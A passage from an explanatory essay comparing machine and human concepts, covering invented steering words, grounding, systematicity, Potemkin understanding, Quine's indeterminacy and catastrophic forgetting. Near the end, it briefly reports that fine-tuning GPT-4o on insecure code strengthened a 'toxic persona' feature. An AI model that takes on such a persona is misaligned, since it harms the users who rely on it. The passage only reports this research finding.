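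One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to both models but not to people. The experiment was informal and compared "lack" only with no added request, so other odd words might also shorten the answers.

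So far, the tests mostly show that people can use new words to control a model. In both studies, the model can take the new words as input but can't output them, so the words can't convey information from the model to people. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a second vector for each word, used for output, so that the model can produce the words too.

### Concepts that an old theory cannot express

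The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described a similar problem in the history of science. He argued that rival theories can have incommensurable concepts, meaning that neither theory can fully express the other's. A student who thinks of mass as how much space something takes up has to rebuild the concept to understand mass as resistance to acceleration.

Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a radically new concept. As Clatterbuck and Gentry explain in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, he held that we learn a concept by confirming a hypothesis about what it means, and that we must be able to represent a hypothesis before we can confirm it. If our existing concepts can't define the new one, we can't represent the hypothesis, so we can't learn the concept.

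One reply is that learners can start from the relations between new concepts. The philosopher Ned Block recalled that his first physics course never defined "force", "mass" and "acceleration" in terms he already knew. He learned how the new words related to one another, as in *F* = *ma*. A student can know that the same force accelerates a larger mass less before knowing what mass is, and can then look for an idea that fits. The psychologist Susan Carey calls a fuller version of this process bootstrapping. Critics object that this account is circular, because learners who can fit their ideas to a relation must already represent that relation.

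Clatterbuck and Gentry answer that learning can change the space in which we compare things. A learner who can only form convex categories can't learn a ring-shaped one. But if the learner measures each point's distance from the centre, the ring becomes an unbroken stretch along that new dimension. Hidden layers do something similar when they recombine the numbers from earlier layers.

By this standard, a new word in a frozen model adds little, because it can call up only behaviour that the existing weights can produce. The chess concepts also seem to add little, since Schut and colleagues report that they often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. The grandmasters may have learned when to apply ideas they already had, which would be useful but would not refute Fodor.

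Examples can teach a concept where a label fails, because they show when an idea applies as well as what it is. How well this works depends on the learner. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found that ten examples in a prompt taught their concepts fairly well to the powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell far short with the small Gemma model. Schut and colleagues chose champions because AlphaZero's ideas were more likely to be just within their reach. Skill would not help with non-robust features, because the learner also has to perceive what the examples have in common. A new network learned to recognise cats from the relabelled dog pictures, but a person who studied the same pictures would see only dogs with the wrong label.

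## Where does the comparison with human concepts break down?

Networks and people can sort objects into the same categories and still differ in other ways. Some differences are limited to particular systems. For example, certain image classifiers rely on texture, and certain language models are poor at ranking birds by how typical they are. Critics also raise broader objections, arguing that a human concept is connected to the world, combines freely with other concepts, means the same thing from one use to the next and takes only a few examples to learn.

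### Learning Chinese from a dictionary

In 1990, Harnad described two versions of the problem of learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In the easier version, the learner already speaks another language. This would be very difficult but perhaps possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, by using their knowledge of a language and the world to guess what the symbols were likely to be about. In the harder version, the learner has no first language. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from the senses.

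A language model trained only on text seems to be in the harder position. One reply is that a large enough web of relations reveals what its symbols stand for. Goldstone and Rogosky quote a 1991 claim by Lenat and Feigenbaum about CYC, a huge database of everyday facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed that if someone replaced every name in it with a code such as G001, they could work out what each name must be. The experiments that matched words with pictures by their relations give this claim some support.

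But Lenat and Feigenbaum planned to use "our knowledge of the world", and the matching experiments used a second system built from pictures. Both are examples of the easier version. They show that someone with grounded concepts could decipher a text-only model's concepts, but not that the model has grounded concepts itself.

If grounding determines what a concept refers to, as Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests, we cannot tell whether a model or a person has grounding by measuring internal relations. But if grounding supplies information, we can test which information is missing.

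### What text leaves out

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 properties with ratings by four models that are now several generations old. Six properties were about how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, and five were about how strongly they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body. The other seven, such as how exciting or how large something is, were not directly about the senses or movement.

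The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows for how many properties they found no evidence that it did:

| Kind of property | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini learned from pictures as well as text, while their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved most on GPT-3.5 for properties closely related to vision. How closely a property was related to vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between those two models, and 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini. This is only suggestive evidence that pictures helped, because the newer models probably differed from the older ones in many other ways. On all six senses, including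 sight, Gemini also agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, so training on pictures was not enough to produce human-level agreement.

GPT-4's results also complicate the objection. Although it has no hands, its ratings for touch and for actions with the hands matched an individual person's ratings slightly better than other people's ratings did. Individual ratings are noisy, so this is easier to achieve than it sounds. People can also learn about a sense they lack. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colours much as sighted people do. But those people could draw on their other senses, and a text-only model has none.

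The best evidence that relations carry much of a concept's content comes from LLaMA3-70B, the text-only model that matched words to descriptions in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. Its accuracy rose from 80 per cent with one worked example in the prompt to 89 per cent with 24. The relations among its concepts also became more stable. The correlation between its similarity matrix and the one it produced after 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24.

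The researchers then tried to mislead the model by pairing the description in question with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The other concepts helped it work out this one, as the conceptual web account would predict.

So text alone seems to provide most of what people know about whether something is pleasant, dangerous or exciting, but only part of what they know about how it looks and feels. The objection applies mainly to text-only models. A vision network gets its input from cameras, so its concepts have some connection to the world, though it can't handle objects.

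### Combining concepts

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity in 1988, and argued that it follows if thoughts are built from parts according to rules, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to be systematic, since we could train one to represent the first thought but not the second. If a network were systematic, they argued, that would be either an accident of its training or a sign that it was implementing a system of symbols and rules.

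Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered part of this challenge in 2023. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, each with its own vocabulary and rules, so the skill that carried over from one to the next was working out what the parts meant and recombining them. In one such language, "dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one, and "fep" means that the preceding item appears three times. Someone who has seen "dax fep" should be able to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. On new combinations in such a language, people gave the systematic answer about 81 per cent of the time and the network about 82 per cent.

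This shows that an ordinary type of network can learn to be systematic. It does not completely refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network needed training designed for that purpose and still failed on some kinds of structure the training hadn't covered. They had asked why we should expect people to be systematic, and a network that becomes systematic only after the right training doesn't explain that.

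Current models combine familiar parts fairly well but unreliably. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 coloured-grid puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale*. Each puzzle shows three examples of a change, and the model must make the same change to ten new grids. A program assembles each puzzle from parts: what the grid contains, which objects to change and what to do to them. For example, "recolour the objects inside the rectangle" and "recolour the objects above this one" differ only in which objects to change.

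The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63 per cent of the new grids correctly, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. The two figures would be the same if a model either understood each rule completely or missed it completely. If errors were equally likely on every grid and independent of each other, the best model would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time (0.63¹⁰). The actual figure lies in between, which suggests that models often find a rule that works for some grids but not for others. All the language models tested were open, so the strongest commercial systems may do better.

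Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles clustered in the hidden layers by the operation they required, such as moving or recolouring, and not by human concepts such as "inside and outside". The models seem to organise the puzzles mainly by operation, though they may still represent "inside", since clusters reveal only the largest differences between activation vectors.

Language models use structure when they combine words. LLaMA3-70B was worse at identifying objects from descriptions when researchers scrambled the words. But people and models may extend grammatical patterns differently. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people could generalise from the form of sentences alone, while the models relied more on meaning. The researchers acknowledge that participants might have treated the task as a word game. The usual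 criticism of models is the opposite, that they handle form without meaning.

Systematicity is a challenge for every kind of network. People aren't perfectly systematic either, since Lake and Baroni's participants gave answers other than the systematic one about a fifth of the time.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

If someone can explain what a haiku is, we expect them to recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams for people rely on this kind of expectation. A few questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and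 then, when asked, recognised that they didn't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it failed to apply the concept at these rates:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
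| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing would score 1. In a second test, models produced examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged them in a separate conversation. Their inconsistency averaged 0.22 on the same doubled scale, meaning their judgements contradicted their earlier answers about 11 per cent of the time. It ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

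The study's main weakness is that it has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students regularly memorise definitions they can't apply. It also says the study inflated its rates by doubling them, and it halves all three. The study's note mentions doubling only for the first rate, so the other two are probably 40 per cent, as in the table. Even with the halved rates, the post's author doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

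Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, draw on the psychological distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. Language models do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. The older model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 per cent when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Definitions of a haiku are also common, whereas a haiku that meets a researcher's particular constraints may never have been written. This could explain much of the gap between defining a concept and applying it, but it hardly excuses the models, because someone who understands counting can count 29 letters as well as 30.

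A model's explanation sometimes matches its behaviour. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. In almost all cases the rule fitted the grid the model had produced, whether or not the grid was correct. The model gave the grid and the rule in response to one request, which makes consistency easier than in two separate conversations.

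*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) nearly repeats the second test on newer models. Ten models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced something and then judged it, using 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.89 for examples of a concept and 0.67 for non-examples. Averaging the two and converting to the earlier scale gives an inconsistency of 0.22, the same as before. The concepts and prompts were different, so this doesn't prove that nothing has improved, but the problem clearly hasn't gone away. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13 on a test where models rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" the right answer and then had to answer it.

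However, a model can consistently apply the wrong concept. On medical cases, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified.

An earlier study by Suresh and colleagues (2023), discussed in *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, studied concepts of tools, reptiles and amphibians and concluded that conceptual structure is coherent in people but not in language models. The LLaMA3-70B results suggest that this conclusion was too pessimistic, at least for hidden layers, although those experiments varied only the examples in the prompt, not the task.

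These findings apply to language models, since a network that only classifies pictures can't define anything. People are inconsistent too. Ku and colleagues note that both people and language models are more likely to accept an argument as valid when they agree with its conclusion, and that both give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

### Could another interpretation fit just as well?

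In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean an attached rabbit part or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't settle which, because all three are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "is the same as". If that phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", then "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part".

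Quine concluded that two complete translations of a language could fit everything its speakers would ever say and still contradict each other. He thought there would then be no fact about which was right, so his claim goes beyond the ordinary problem of having too little evidence.

A researcher who labels a feature "rabbit" is in a similar position to the linguist. Many alternative labels are easy to rule out. For example, pictures of rabbits indoors and hedgehogs on lawns can show whether the feature means "small animal on grass". Causal tests exclude labels that fit the same pictures but predict different effects. If adding one "rabbit" feature to a model that counts objects in a scene raises its answer by one, the feature seems to stand for whole rabbits, because a rabbit has many parts. But this assumes that we have labelled the counting mechanism correctly. If the mechanism counts the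 animals that parts belong to, "rabbit part" also fits the result. Causal tests can therefore rule out a label if we keep our other labels fixed, but not if we adjust the other labels to fit it.

Known pairs can break ties between equally good pairings, but they can't exclude "rabbit part", because a captioned picture of a rabbit is also a picture of rabbit parts.

Quine's argument applies to every network, but it also applies to people, even two speakers of the same language, so it doesn't show that networks have worse concepts than we do. In practice, though, we can assume less about a network than about a person. Quine's linguist and the speaker have similar bodies and needs, so it is reasonable to guess that both pay attention to whole rabbits. If a network groups animals with cages, or recognises cats by patterns that people can't see, the label that seems most natural to us may be wrong.

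### How many examples does a concept take?

In 2015, Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character, written by someone else, among 20. People were wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Networks usually learn from far more data. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

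These figures are not directly comparable, because the people already knew how to read and write, while GPT-3 started with random weights. A trained network can also learn from a few examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned new concepts fairly well from ten examples in a prompt. Counting only words also ignores everything else a child learns from, and Xu and colleagues suggest that interacting with the real world may reduce how much language a learner needs. The gap is still enormous for language models trained from scratch, but it is much smaller for new concepts that a trained model can build from old ones.

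### Do concepts survive further training?

A concept that a model learns from a prompt is usually gone in the next conversation, because the model's weights haven't changed. Making it last requires further training, which can damage what the model learned earlier. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It lost the first set of sums while learning the second. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and mixing old examples with the new ones reduces it.

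Large models do not usually lose their concepts so completely, but the concepts can change. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its "toxic persona" feature became stronger but kept its role. During training, Stockfish's notion of a threat became easier to read from AlphaZero's network, then harder. Researchers therefore need to check labels again after further training, because a label that was correct before may now be wrong.

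People's concepts also change as they learn. Goldstone found in experiments that people who learn two closely related concepts together tend to exaggerate the differences and pay less attention to the features the concepts share. But someone who learns to add two does not normally forget how to add one.
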